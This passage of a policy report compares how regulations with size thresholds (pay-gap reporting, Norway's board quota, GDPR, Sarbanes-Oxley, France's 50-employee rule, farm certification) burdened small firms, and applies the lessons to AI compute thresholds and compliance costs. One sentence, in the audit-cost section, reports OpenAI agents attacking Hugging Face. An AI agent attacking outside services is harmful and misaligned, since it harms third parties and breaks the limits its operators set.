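The result may also be specific to its period. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a Census Bureau working paper, applied a design based on Miller's to data from 2000 to 2014 and found no effect on hiring or on the employment share of any minority group. Weaker enforcement or other employers catching up could explain the difference.

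The Labor Department's rule removing the contractor regulations took effect on 26 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Neither study gives much reason to expect a sudden fall in minority employment. If Miller is right, former contractors will keep their hiring practices, and if the later paper is right, the regulations had already stopped mattering. But Miller studied firms that left the regime one at a time while it still applied to others, which differs from abolishing it for everyone.

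### Pay-gap reporting in Britain and Denmark

Britain first tried a voluntary scheme called Think, Act, Report, aimed at organisations with at least 150 employees. Almost 300 joined, and very few published their pay gaps. Since 2018 every firm with at least 250 employees has had to publish yearly figures on its own website and a government one. The figures include the gaps between men's and women's average and median pay, and the share of women in each quarter of the firm's pay scale.

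Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, count about 10,500 firms under the rule, which make up 0.4% of British firms but account for 40% of employment. Fewer than 600 firms below the threshold publish the figures each year, less than 0.1% of such firms. That is a fair measure of how often firms disclose voluntarily when nobody is pressing them to. The AI companies that published safety frameworks voluntarily, by contrast, had governments and journalists watching them.

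To measure the effect, Blundell and colleagues compared employees of firms just above the threshold, with up to 300 staff, with employees of firms that had at least 200 but fewer than 250. A firm might shrink to escape the duty, so they classified each one by its size in 2015, before the government began consulting on the rule. (They found no significant pile-up of firms just below 250.) Their estimate is a difference between differences:

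effect = (women's pay change − men's pay change) in firms above the threshold − the same figure in firms below it

From 2013 to 2021, the rule narrowed the hourly pay gap between men and women in the larger firms by about three percentage points. Women in these firms had earned 16% less per hour than men, so the rule closed 19% of the gap, or about 50 pence an hour. The gap narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly, ending up 2.9% lower than it would otherwise have been. Women's pay did not change significantly.

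A firm faces no penalty for a wide pay gap, only for failing to publish it, so firms may have responded to avoid public embarrassment. Firms with wider gaps did worse in reputation surveys, and firms that had spent more on advertising before the rule responded more strongly. Blundell and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They also point to Austria, where firms show pay data only to their own staff and another research team found no effect.

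Denmark complicates that explanation. Its 2006 law requires firms with at least 35 employees to give their staff pay statistics by sex, without publishing them. Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, compared firms on either side of the threshold before and after the law. The pay gap narrowed by two percentage points, or 13%, again mostly because men's pay grew more slowly. The Danish threshold is about a seventh of the British one, so reporting can change behaviour even at quite small firms.

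The UK government's five-year review of its rule cites estimates of 14% and 19% from two studies. Blundell and colleagues later merged these studies into one paper, so the two estimates should not count as independent confirmation. All these estimates also come from firms close to a threshold, and the British one could easily be wrong for a bank with 50,000 staff. A study of AI developers just above 10^26 operations would have the same weakness, because the largest laboratories may react differently.

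### Norway's quota and the firms that left

Norway's board quota imposed a much heavier duty. In February 2002 a minister announced a plan to require about 40% of each sex on the boards of public limited companies (ASA). Private limited companies (AS) were exempt whatever their size. Parliament passed the law in 2003 on the understanding that the government would drop the quota if firms met it voluntarily by 2005. They did not, so the government made it compulsory and gave them two years to comply. The penalty was liquidation, though no firm has been liquidated for breaking the rule.

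This sequence is a rare test of a voluntary target backed by a legal threat. Women held 5% of the seats on ASA boards in 2002 and about 40% by the end of 2007, according to *Does Mandatory Board Gender-Balancing Reduce Firm Value?* (Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn, 2022). Most of the rise came in the two years when the target was compulsory.

Some firms also found an easier way to comply, by changing the size of their boards. Because the quota rounds unevenly, boards of four and five both need two women. The table gives the minimum number of women for the most common board sizes and the share of ASA boards of each size before and after the quota.

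| Directors | Minimum of each sex | Share of board | Boards of this size, 2001 | Boards of this size, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 25% | 26% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 21% | 12% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 26% | 43% |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 16% | 7% |
| 7 | 3 | 43% | 9% | 9% |

An all-male board of four that added a seat had to remove only one man to make room for two women. A board of six that dropped a seat needed two women instead of three. Eckbo and colleagues think this may explain why boards moved to five seats.

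A firm could avoid the quota entirely by becoming an AS. Bøhren and Staubo (2013), in *Does mandatory gender balance work?*, found that 51% of the ASAs that existed when the law passed, leaving out those that merged or went bankrupt, had done so by the time it became binding. They describe the choice with a simple sum:

benefit of leaving = cost of complying − benefit of complying − other benefits of being an ASA

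The last term differs greatly between firms. A company on the stock exchange must be an ASA, so it would have lost its listing by leaving, and only 3.3% of listed firms left in an average year. Unlisted ASAs had little to lose, and 12.1% left in an average year. Small and young firms also left more often, which fits the idea that finding new directors costs about the same at any size. But size had a small effect compared with a listing, which cut the odds of leaving by 69%.

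Eckbo and colleagues dispute that the quota drove these departures. They argue that if firms were escaping it, those with few women on their boards should have been the ones to leave. Among 264 unlisted ASAs, however, the number of women a firm still needed to meet the quota did not predict whether it left when they compared firms within the same year. Bøhren and Staubo had found such a link, but they pooled the years. Because boards everywhere were adding women, firms that left early had fewer women than the average for the whole period. Eckbo and colleagues think many of the firms had given up plans to go public. Cathrine Seierstad, a Norwegian management professor, also said in kjonnsforskning.no's *Gender quotas on corporate boards?* (2023) that few companies gave the quota as their main reason for leaving.

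This criticism weakens only one of Bøhren and Staubo's two tests. In the other, they compared Norway with its neighbours, which had no quota, and found that the number of ASAs fell 42% relative to the equivalent Danish companies. That comparison has a different problem: the ASA form dated only from 1996 and had grown quickly until 2001, so some firms would probably have abandoned it anyway. The quota probably pushed some firms out, though fewer than half of them.

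In 2023 the Norwegian government proposed extending the quota to the largest AS companies, about 3–7% of all AS companies. Large firms could then not avoid the quota by changing their legal form, and small firms would have no need to.

An AI developer can make the same calculation. Staying below 10^26 operations usually means accepting a weaker model, the equivalent of a firm losing its listing. Distillation reduces this loss. Developers are therefore most likely to leave a compute regime when they can get nearly the same model with less compute, even if their compliance costs are small. The European Commission can partly address this by designating models below the threshold, much as Norway proposed covering firms that had changed form.

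### Whether the quota cost shareholders money

*The Changing of the Boards* (Ahern and Dittmar, 2012) provides the best-known estimate of the quota's cost. It estimates that about 30% of the members of an average board had to change. Listed firms with no women directors lost 3.5% of their value in the days around the February 2002 announcement. Later summaries put the longer-run fall in market value per unit of assets at 15% or 20% for the most affected firms.

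Eckbo and colleagues object to the statistics. Ahern and Dittmar treated the firms' share prices as independent of one another, but the news reached every firm on the same day, and share prices tend to move together. Ninety-four firms therefore provide much less evidence than 94 separate experiments would. If *N* is the number of firms and *ρ* the average correlation between their returns, the true margin of error is larger by this factor:

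√(1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 94 firms and a correlation of 0.10, which is typical in Oslo, the margin of error grows by a factor of 3.2. A loss that looked three times as large as its margin of error would then be slightly smaller than it. The timing is also awkward, because the largest daily fall came on the Monday after the announcement, following weekend news that made the quota *less* likely.

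Eckbo and colleagues estimate that the firms lacking the most women lost 1.2% over two days. Their p-value, the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the quota had no effect, implies a range from a loss of about 4.6% to a gain of about 2.2%. The estimate is therefore statistically indistinguishable from both zero and a 3.5% loss, so the announcement cannot settle the argument. The longer record supports Eckbo and colleagues better. Over 2001 to 2013, they found no lasting difference in profitability between ASAs and large private companies. A drop in 2008 coincided with the financial crisis.

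Small firms may have done worse than this average. In *Mandatory gender balance and board independence*, Bøhren and Staubo associate the quota with lower firm value, with the largest losses at small, young, profitable, unlisted firms. They suggest that such firms relied on directors with close ties to the company for advice, and that the new women directors were more often independent. These are roughly the firms that could leave most easily, so those that stayed may have been unusual.

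### California's law and Nasdaq's rule

California's Senate Bill 826, signed in September 2018, required listed companies with their main offices in the state to have at least one woman director by the end of 2019. By the end of 2021 they needed two or three, depending on the size of the board. The law applied to 602 companies.

On the next trading day these companies' shares fell by an average of 1.2%, or about $60 billion. Eckbo and colleagues doubt that the law was the cause, since the governor had decided on 183 bills that weekend and earlier votes on this one had not moved prices. The fall is also implausibly large for an effect of the law. The maximum fine was $900,000 a year, so if all 602 companies had ignored the law, the fines would have totaled $542 million a year. To explain the fall, investors would have had to expect more than a century of such fines. Predictions that a modest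 duty will ruin an industry should be checked in the same way.

A company could also have escaped the law by reporting a different main office, a term with no legal definition. In May 2022 a Los Angeles court ruled that the law violated California's constitution.

The Nasdaq stock exchange took a milder approach, which the federal securities regulator approved in August 2021. Listed companies had to publish diversity figures for their boards and either have at least two directors from under-represented groups or explain why they did not. The terms were lighter for small companies. A board of five or fewer needed only one such director, and smaller companies could meet the target with two women. A company of any size could meet the director requirement with little effort by writing a paragraph of explanation. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in December 2024, finding that the regulator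 had no authority to approve it.

A disclose-or-explain rule resembles the NeurIPS checklist, which lets researchers answer "no" with a reason. Small organisations can decline to disclose if they explain why, so outsiders can still see who has refused. Most AI laws exempt small developers altogether, so outsiders learn nothing about them from these laws.

### How employers' procedures became compliance

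The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent decades studying how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination but doesn't explain what an employer must do to avoid it. In *Working Law* (2016), she describes how personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, complaint procedures and equal-opportunity offices, which other employers copied. Managers came to treat these measures as proof that the firm was obeying the law, lawyers argued cases on that basis, and judges gradually accepted the argument. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that regulated organisations produce the standard by which courts judge them.

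Edelman and colleagues analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They found that judges became more likely over time to treat the existence of a procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether it worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court partly adopted this approach when it allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care, typically with a complaint procedure that the employee had failed to use.

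Some of the procedures worked. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared them in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), using EEO-1 forms from 708 private workplaces for 1971 to 2002 and a survey of which procedures each had adopted. Diversity training and performance reviews for managers did least to increase the number of women and black people in management. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. Making particular people responsible for results, for example through a task force or a dedicated member of staff, worked best and made the other programmes more effective.

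AI safety frameworks have closely followed the first steps in Edelman's account. Companies wrote them voluntarily, others copied the format, California required them of large developers, and auditors in Illinois will mainly check that developers have and follow them. Courts have not yet taken the final step of treating a framework as proof of reasonable care, but lawyers already recommend the NIST and ISO checklists for that purpose.

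Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's findings are a reason to check who is accountable inside a company before counting its documents. The internal teams and board committees in the White House accord resemble the measures that worked best for employers. A firm with a dozen staff could easily make one person responsible but would struggle to produce the paperwork of a large personnel department. If courts and customers look mainly for paperwork, a careful small firm can appear worse than a careless large one.

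Employers may also lose official guidance while remaining liable. Since 1978, federal guidelines have explained how to show that a hiring test is relevant to the job. In October 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a rule withdrawing much of its version. National Law Review points out that an employer could still be sued over a test's unequal effects, because that liability comes from the Civil Rights Act itself. Large firms can pay specialists to defend their tests, so small firms need the free guidance more. Colorado's firms were in a similar position after the state repealed the legal defence for following NIST's framework.

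### Headcount, compute and risk

Headcount is a sensible threshold for diversity rules because the possible harm grows with the number of employees. A firm with 90 staff can underpay or pass over only a limited number of people. Britain's threshold leaves out 99.6% of firms, but officials know roughly how many people those firms employ.

Nothing similar holds for AI developers. A laboratory with 20 staff would fall below every headcount threshold in this section. If it had raised $3 billion, it could pay for about 20 training runs of 10^26 operations at the earlier price of $139 million each, and millions of people might use the result. A compute threshold is a much better measure than headcount because it would cover this laboratory. But it misses developers who fine-tune or distil a powerful model using little compute, and nobody can estimate their share of the risk.

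The complaint about reach is therefore more serious for AI than for diversity rules, where exempting small firms removes a fairly predictable amount of protection. The reporting rules lend little support to the complaint about burden, since Britain's firms did not visibly shrink to avoid publishing a few numbers. Many Norwegian firms did leave the scope of their country's rule, but it required replacing a third of the board, and unlisted companies could leave at almost no cost.

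Researchers can also measure an outcome of diversity rules. Employers report what they pay, so researchers could see that the British pay gap narrowed because men got slower raises. No yearly figure exists for the risk that an AI model will help someone build a weapon. Researchers can count how many developers have frameworks, but it is much harder to learn whether the frameworks made the developers' models safer.

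## Privacy, audit and farm-safety rules: measured effects on small producers

Most diversity rules exempt small employers, so they provide little evidence of how small firms fare when a rule covers everyone or when customers impose it. The European Union's privacy law covers almost everyone, and European supermarkets have made a voluntary farm standard a condition of sale. American audit law also exempts small companies, and it provides unusually precise evidence of what firms will do to keep an exemption.

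### A privacy law with almost no exemption

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to organisations anywhere in the world that target people in the EU and handle their personal data, which includes IP addresses and cookie identifiers. Firms must limit the data they collect, protect it, and let people see, correct and erase it. Small firms can skip some record-keeping but otherwise have the same duties as large firms such as Google. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, so the limit for small firms is the fixed sum. The AI Act similarly sets a fixed sum as the limit for small providers of AI models.

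Websites use outside suppliers for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video. A visitor's browser contacts these suppliers when it loads a page, so researchers can see which ones each site uses. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) loaded the home pages of 27,303 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. The average site used 14.5 suppliers just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of about 15%.

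To find out which suppliers lost, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. It adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

The index is 2,500 when four suppliers each have 25% of the market, and 10,000 when there is a monopoly. It rose by 17% in a week because websites mostly kept the big suppliers and dropped the others. It would not have changed if every supplier had lost the same proportion of its customers.

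| Type of supplier | Average per site before | Change in use after a week | Change in concentration after a week | Change in concentration by December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.5 | −14% | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising | 4.4 | −24% | +25% | +6% |
| Hosting | 1.8 | −10% | +2% | −2% |
| Audience measurement | 1.3 | −11% | +6% | 0% |
| Social media | 0.8 | −12% | +4% | −4% |

Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Without the suppliers that Google and Facebook own, the index would have fallen by 6%, so those two companies account for the whole increase.

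Concentration seems to have risen because websites chose larger suppliers. One theory before the law was that consumers would more readily give consent to firms they had heard of, but concentration rose by similar amounts at sites with and without a tool for requesting consent. A website is liable for sharing data unlawfully, and it may have thought a large supplier more useful or less likely to get it into trouble. Small suppliers therefore lost business because of their customers' caution as well as their own compliance costs.

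The study's weakness is that it has no control group. Websites outside Europe also changed their behaviour, so Johnson and colleagues could only compare the same sites before and after the deadline. That comparison works well for the sudden drop, three quarters of which happened within days, but badly for the recovery by December, since websites had been adding suppliers every year anyway. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and some websites may have stopped worrying about enforcement. The recovery is therefore poor evidence that a strictly enforced privacy law would have left small suppliers unharmed.

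*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose while most suppliers lost market share. Although the law did not bind them, sites with audiences outside the EU cut their connections to suppliers.

### The apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives a much larger estimate for phone apps, using quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps available fell by about 32% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. The number of new apps launched each quarter fell by 47%.

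The apps that left together accounted for about 3.3% of usage, so consumers lost little from their exit. Janßen and colleagues worry more about the apps that were never launched. Developers can rarely predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of attempts may also nearly halve the number of successes. Consistent with this, the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Using a model of how readily users switch between apps, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from the app market.

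In *Response* (2022), the Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns object that Google removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would soon have to meet newer technical requirements, then began its first large removal of outdated apps in ten years. The number of apps in its store dropped by 116,654 in a single day, almost two months before the privacy law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop.

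Janßen and colleagues looked for evidence that the privacy law caused the exits. Among apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, which could explain the difference. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of European apps disappeared, which was within the range of 38% to 50% for six countries that included India, Japan and Russia. The law may have affected developers everywhere, or the exits may have had another cause.

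The evidence on new apps is stronger. Launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. But Apple had tightened its own rules in 2017, when it began rejecting apps built from commercial templates. The best evidence that the law mattered comes from an October 2019 survey of 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These effects are substantial but much smaller than a third of the market.

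Johnson and colleagues rank suppliers by how many websites use them, and Janßen and colleagues count apps, some of which belong to large companies. Neither privacy study sorts firms by size, so while both are consistent with a heavier burden on small firms, they don't show that the law fell hardest on the smallest ones.

### An audit rule that exempts companies below $75 million

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures for preventing errors and fraud in its accounts, and an outside auditor to check them. Small companies complained that this would cost them too much. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman cite an industry association's estimate that compliance cost multibillion-dollar companies about 0.5% of revenue and small ones up to 3%.

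In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, delayed the rule for companies with a "public float" (the market value of shares not held by insiders) of less than $75 million. The SEC repeatedly extended the delay. These companies had to make the assessment themselves from 2007, but Congress permanently exempted them from the outside audit in 2010.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the rule's delay for smaller companies as a natural experiment, comparing companies just above the float threshold with those just below it. Because some companies had already reduced their float to avoid the rule, which would have biased a simple comparison, Iliev also used each company's float in 2002, before the threshold could have been known. The rule made companies report their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, but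 it also raised their costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. An early version of the paper found that small companies' audit fees doubled in the first year.

That first year may have been unusually expensive because there were too few qualified auditors and managers had no official guidance. The comparison also covers only companies worth about $75 million, so it can't establish what the audit would have cost a $5 million company or whether it was worthwhile for a $50 billion one.

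### Bunching below the line

Economists can estimate how much firms dislike a legal duty that begins at a certain size by measuring bunching, the clustering of firms just below that size.

Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, collected about 161,000 annual reports of public float and counted how many fell in each $1 million range between $50 million and $150 million. Without a threshold, the counts should fall gradually as float rises, because there are more small companies than large ones. Dharmapala fitted a smooth curve to the counts far from the $75 million threshold and extended it across the range near the threshold to estimate how many companies would have been there without the rule.

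From 1993 to 2002 the bars near $75 million followed the curve. From 2003 to 2015 they rose above it on the left of the line and dipped below it on the right. The curve predicted 1,334 reports between $66 million and $75 million, and there were 257 more than that:

excess = 257 ÷ 1,334 ≈ 19%

Companies clustered at two levels of public float, just below $75 million and, in larger numbers, between $69 million and $71 million. The larger cluster makes sense because the SEC measured float on one day a year, and a company can't control its share price on that day. A cautious company would leave room for a sudden rise.

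The size of the excess implies that companies near the line reduced their float by about $1.7 million on average. From this, Dharmapala calculates that the audit cost them $4 million to $6 million more than it was worth to them over all the years they expected to remain near the line. For a company with $75 million of float, that is 5% to 8% of the float.

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) studied how companies stayed small by comparing exempt companies with slightly larger ones that already had to comply, before and after the law. Exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float below $75 million a year later. Those with at least $45 million of float cut their investment by 3.3% of total assets, relative to smaller exempt companies that had less reason to worry about crossing the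 line. They also paid out more cash to shareholders. Exempt companies as a group tended to publish bad news and report lower earnings in the quarter when the SEC measured their float.

These companies had a strong reason to avoid crossing the threshold even once. Before 2006, a company that had crossed it could regain its exemption only after both its float and its revenue had been below $25 million for two years. A company whose float rose from $74 million to $76 million after one good day on the stock market could have to undergo the audit for years.

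Managers may have avoided auditors for reasons other than cost. An owner using company money for private purposes would dislike an inspection even if it were free. Gao and colleagues did not try to separate this motive from the cost of compliance. Dharmapala did, by excluding companies whose insiders had unusually strong control, and the bunching remained. But the estimate of $4 million to $6 million depends on further assumptions. The gap above the threshold was also smaller than the bunching below it until Dharmapala re-estimated the curve using pre-2003 data.

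In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting far more companies from the outside audit by requiring it only of those with at least $2 billion of float, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. About 81% of reporting companies would be exempt, but they hold only 6.5% of total float. The plan would also reduce bunching by short-term tricks, because it would average the share price over ten business days and change a company's status only after it crossed the threshold in two consecutive years.

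Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, argues that Congress meant its lighter regime for newly listed companies to be a temporary step toward full regulation. Under the proposal, most companies could stay in a light regime permanently.

### France's 50-employee line

French labour law imposed more severe duties. In the period that Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), a firm with 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow a more expensive procedure for large redundancies. The number of firms reporting each headcount declined smoothly up to 49 employees, then fell by more than half at 50.

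Using data from 1995 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost firms above the size threshold as much as a 2.3% tax on wages. Their main estimate of the total loss was 3.4% of French GDP, mostly because French wages are slow to fall, so the rules cause unemployment. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3%. Workers lost the most and large firms lost less, while small firms gained because they were exempt and their larger competitors had to comply.

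The best objection comes from Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, who later compared firms' declared headcounts with payroll records and concluded that many firms reporting 49 staff actually had more. Such firms were hiding their size rather than refusing to grow, so the estimated damage to the economy is less convincing, although this hardly suggests that firms found the rules cheap to follow. Any threshold that relies on self-reported figures, as the compute thresholds for AI do, could have the same problem.

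### Compliance costs at firms of every size

The evidence above concerns firms near a particular threshold. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) instead estimates the cost of complying with all American regulation at once. It combines detailed records of the occupations on American employers' payrolls from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of each occupation's tasks to calculate how much each employer spent on staff who do compliance work. The average was about 1.3% of the wage bill.

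Trebbi and colleagues found that this percentage rose with workplace size up to about 500 employees and then fell. If compliance were simply a fixed cost, the percentage would be highest in the smallest workplaces and fall steadily with size. A likely reason for the initial rise is that American law exempts small firms from many rules. A business with 500 employees has to follow most of those rules but can't spread the cost over as many employees as one with 20,000.

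This is good evidence against the belief that the smallest firms always pay the most, but it covers only employees' time. A shop that pays an outside accountant, or whose owner does the paperwork, would seem to spend very little. Small firms probably rely on both more than large ones do, so the true percentage for them is higher than the estimate. The results also reflect the current rules, including their exemptions, so they don't predict what small firms would pay under a new rule without exemptions.

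### A farm checklist that supermarkets required

European retailers created a standard for safe farming in the late 1990s, now called GLOBALG.A.P. It covers matters such as pesticide storage, hygiene and record-keeping, and independent certifiers inspect the farms. No law requires it, but many European supermarkets won't buy fruit and vegetables without the certificate, so African farmers who want to sell to them must have one. Small farmers can apply as a group and share the cost of the inspection.

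Researchers who studied these farmers reached different conclusions. In Kenya, Graffham, Karehu and MacGregor (2007) found that more than half of the small vegetable growers in their survey had given up on certification or lost their place with an exporter. Asfaw, Mithöfer and Waibel also surveyed small Kenyan growers and found that those who adopted the standard earned more from their crops. In Madagascar, Subervie and Vagneron (2013) found that certified lychee growers sold more fruit at better prices than similar uncertified growers.

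These results are compatible because they concern different farmers. Graffham and colleagues counted growers who dropped out, while the other two studies measured gains among growers who got certified. Certified growers tend to be better off already, or to have an exporter or aid agency that pays part of the cost. Subervie and Vagneron matched farmers on characteristics they could observe, but an exporter choosing whom to help may know that one farmer is more reliable than another with the same land and education. The Kenyan study can't show how many of the growers who left would have lost their contracts anyway as exporters moved to larger farms.

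Maertens and Swinnen (2009) studied Senegal's green bean exports as European public and private food standards became stricter. Small farmers under contract grew nearly all of the exported beans in 1999 but only about half by 2005, as exporters shifted production to their own estates, which were easier to supervise than hundreds of small plots. Poor families in the area still gained overall, because the estates hired many of them. This result might satisfy a government that cares about rural poverty, but not one that wants independent small producers.

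### What to expect from each kind of rule

A rule that exempts small firms should protect most of them well, since firms far below the threshold have no reason to change anything. Firms just above it are worst off because they bear the full duty with little revenue to pay for it. The peak that Trebbi and colleagues found at 500 employees suggests the same about regulation in general. Some firms below the threshold will hold back investment or misreport their size, and more will do so when the duty is expensive and begins all at once. Legislators can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by phasing in duties and averaging firm size over time.

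When a rule exempts nobody, the greatest harm to small firms may come from their customers' decisions. The websites in Johnson and colleagues' study kept the suppliers they knew rather than calculating each one's compliance costs. The losses are likely to come quickly and then shrink if regulators do little, so it is hard to say how much harm serious enforcement would do. New products are probably more vulnerable than existing ones, because a developer who has already built a product can often afford to keep it running.

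When buyers enforce a checklist, legal exemptions don't help small producers, and the outcome depends on who pays for certification. Those with support from a buyer or donor can do better than before, while those without it may lose the market. Buyers also save money by dealing with fewer suppliers, so they may prefer large ones even when small ones have the same certificate. Group certification reduces the cost problem but not this preference for large suppliers. An AI startup that sells to hospitals is in a similar position to a Kenyan bean grower, except that it probably has no equivalent of an exporter to pay for its audit.

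## How such rules put small AI developers at a disadvantage

Researchers have measured how privacy law affected small internet suppliers, but nobody has done the same for AI rules and small developers. Even Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigns for lighter rules on startups, concedes in an essay that judges who must weigh the costs of a state AI law against its benefits "almost never have the data". The available evidence consists of a few cost estimates, most of them from people with a stake in the answer, and some reported prices and delays.

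### What compliance costs

Sacks's objection about fixed costs rests on simple division. Suppose that a set of safety duties costs $3 million a year:

$3 million ÷ $20 million = 15%

$3 million ÷ $2 billion = 0.15%

A $3 million cost would take about a seventh of the smaller developer's budget but very little of the larger one's. That figure is hypothetical, and most real estimates are lower.

The most detailed cost estimate is from The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules for large models. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a draft of the Act that would have required every developer of a foundation model to evaluate the model, involve outside experts, and keep technical documentation and a quality management system (written procedures for controlling how a product is made).

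| Training compute | Internal evaluations | Outside evaluation | Paperwork | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible, but its figures also support Sacks, because using a hundred times more compute multiplies the costs by only 1.7. The costs are a small percentage of spending in its estimates because it assumed that even the smallest developer buys its chips outright and pays its staff €41 million a year, about half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll. For a startup that rented its chips and spent €4.5 million on the whole project, they would be about 18%.

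Under the Act as passed, that startup would pay much less to comply. Only models with systemic risk, usually those above 10^25 operations, need the evaluations. Of the €360,000 for paperwork, €330,000 is for the quality management system, which the final rules for general-purpose models do not require. The remaining documentation would cost at most €30,000, or less than 1% of the startup's budget. That figure excludes the copyright policy and the summary of training data, which The Future Society did not price.

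Academic papers tend to quote larger numbers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both repeat estimates that the Act could cost up to €400,000, or up to 17% of a system's development cost. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models, and concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

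ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that there was already a dispute over which costs to count. Ben Mueller, who wrote a critical study for the Center for Data Innovation, included the cost of setting up a quality management system. European Commission staff called that misleading because, they said, most companies making AI systems already had one. Both may have been right about different firms. A medical device manufacturer has such a system, but a startup with a dozen staff probably doesn't, so an average that leaves out the setup cost understates what the startup pays.

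Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which had less of a stake, estimated in 2024 that compliance for a high-risk system costs roughly $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. These costs do not depend on training compute. For a developer with a $20 million budget, they equal 3% of the budget at first and 0.5% a year after that.

The dispute over the American reporting rule involved much smaller sums. The Commerce Department estimated that the rule would take each of 15 companies 333 hours a year, and several trade groups told it that this was far too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites a guess of $570,000 to $815,500 a year from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Rinehart, who works at AEI, then asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and they answered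 280, 380 and 1,140 hours.

Rinehart took this as a sign that officials underestimate such costs, but one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure and another's was only slightly above it. The estimates varied fourfold, which mostly suggests that they were guesses. Which one was right also matters little, since even the highest dollar estimate is about 0.6% of the cost of a training run at the threshold.

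The cost of outside audits is harder to estimate, since Illinois will not require any until 2028. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 of credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the credits free. A startup with a $20 million budget that had to buy that much computing would spend 2% of its budget on a single incident, before paying the investigators.

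Salaries would add to the cost. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, needs $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year, so five people working for three months would cost about $580,000 at that rate. AVERI's budget is only a rough guide to what an auditor would charge, but it suggests that $3 million a year is high for one audit and not absurd for a full set of duties.

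### Finding out that a law does not apply

A developer far below every threshold still has to find out that it is below them. State legislators introduce more than a thousand AI bills a year. Perault describes startups with no compliance team or even a general counsel, which might owe safety data in some states, copyright information in another and warning labels in a third. Guido Appenzeller says in a conversation published by a16z that a law written with a large company in mind can put a startup with no lawyers out of business.

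One objection is that every startup hires help for matters outside its product, such as leases, payroll, taxes and patents, and few people consider these needs a barrier to entry. Most AI bills never pass, and one person with a free legislative database and a chatbot subscription can build a basic tracker for them in under an hour.

The reply that such rules spare small developers is convincing for laws that use compute thresholds. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) states that neither California's law nor New York's original one was aimed at small developers. A firm that has used 10^23 operations can tell without a lawyer that it is below the threshold of 10^26, which is a thousand times higher.

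Rules that depend on how customers use a product can put small developers at a disadvantage. Firms in Colorado spent two years preparing for a law that the state repealed before it took effect, and they can't recover that money. A large company can prepare for several versions of a law at once, while a small one has to guess which version will take effect or wait to find out.

### Requirements that arrive through other companies

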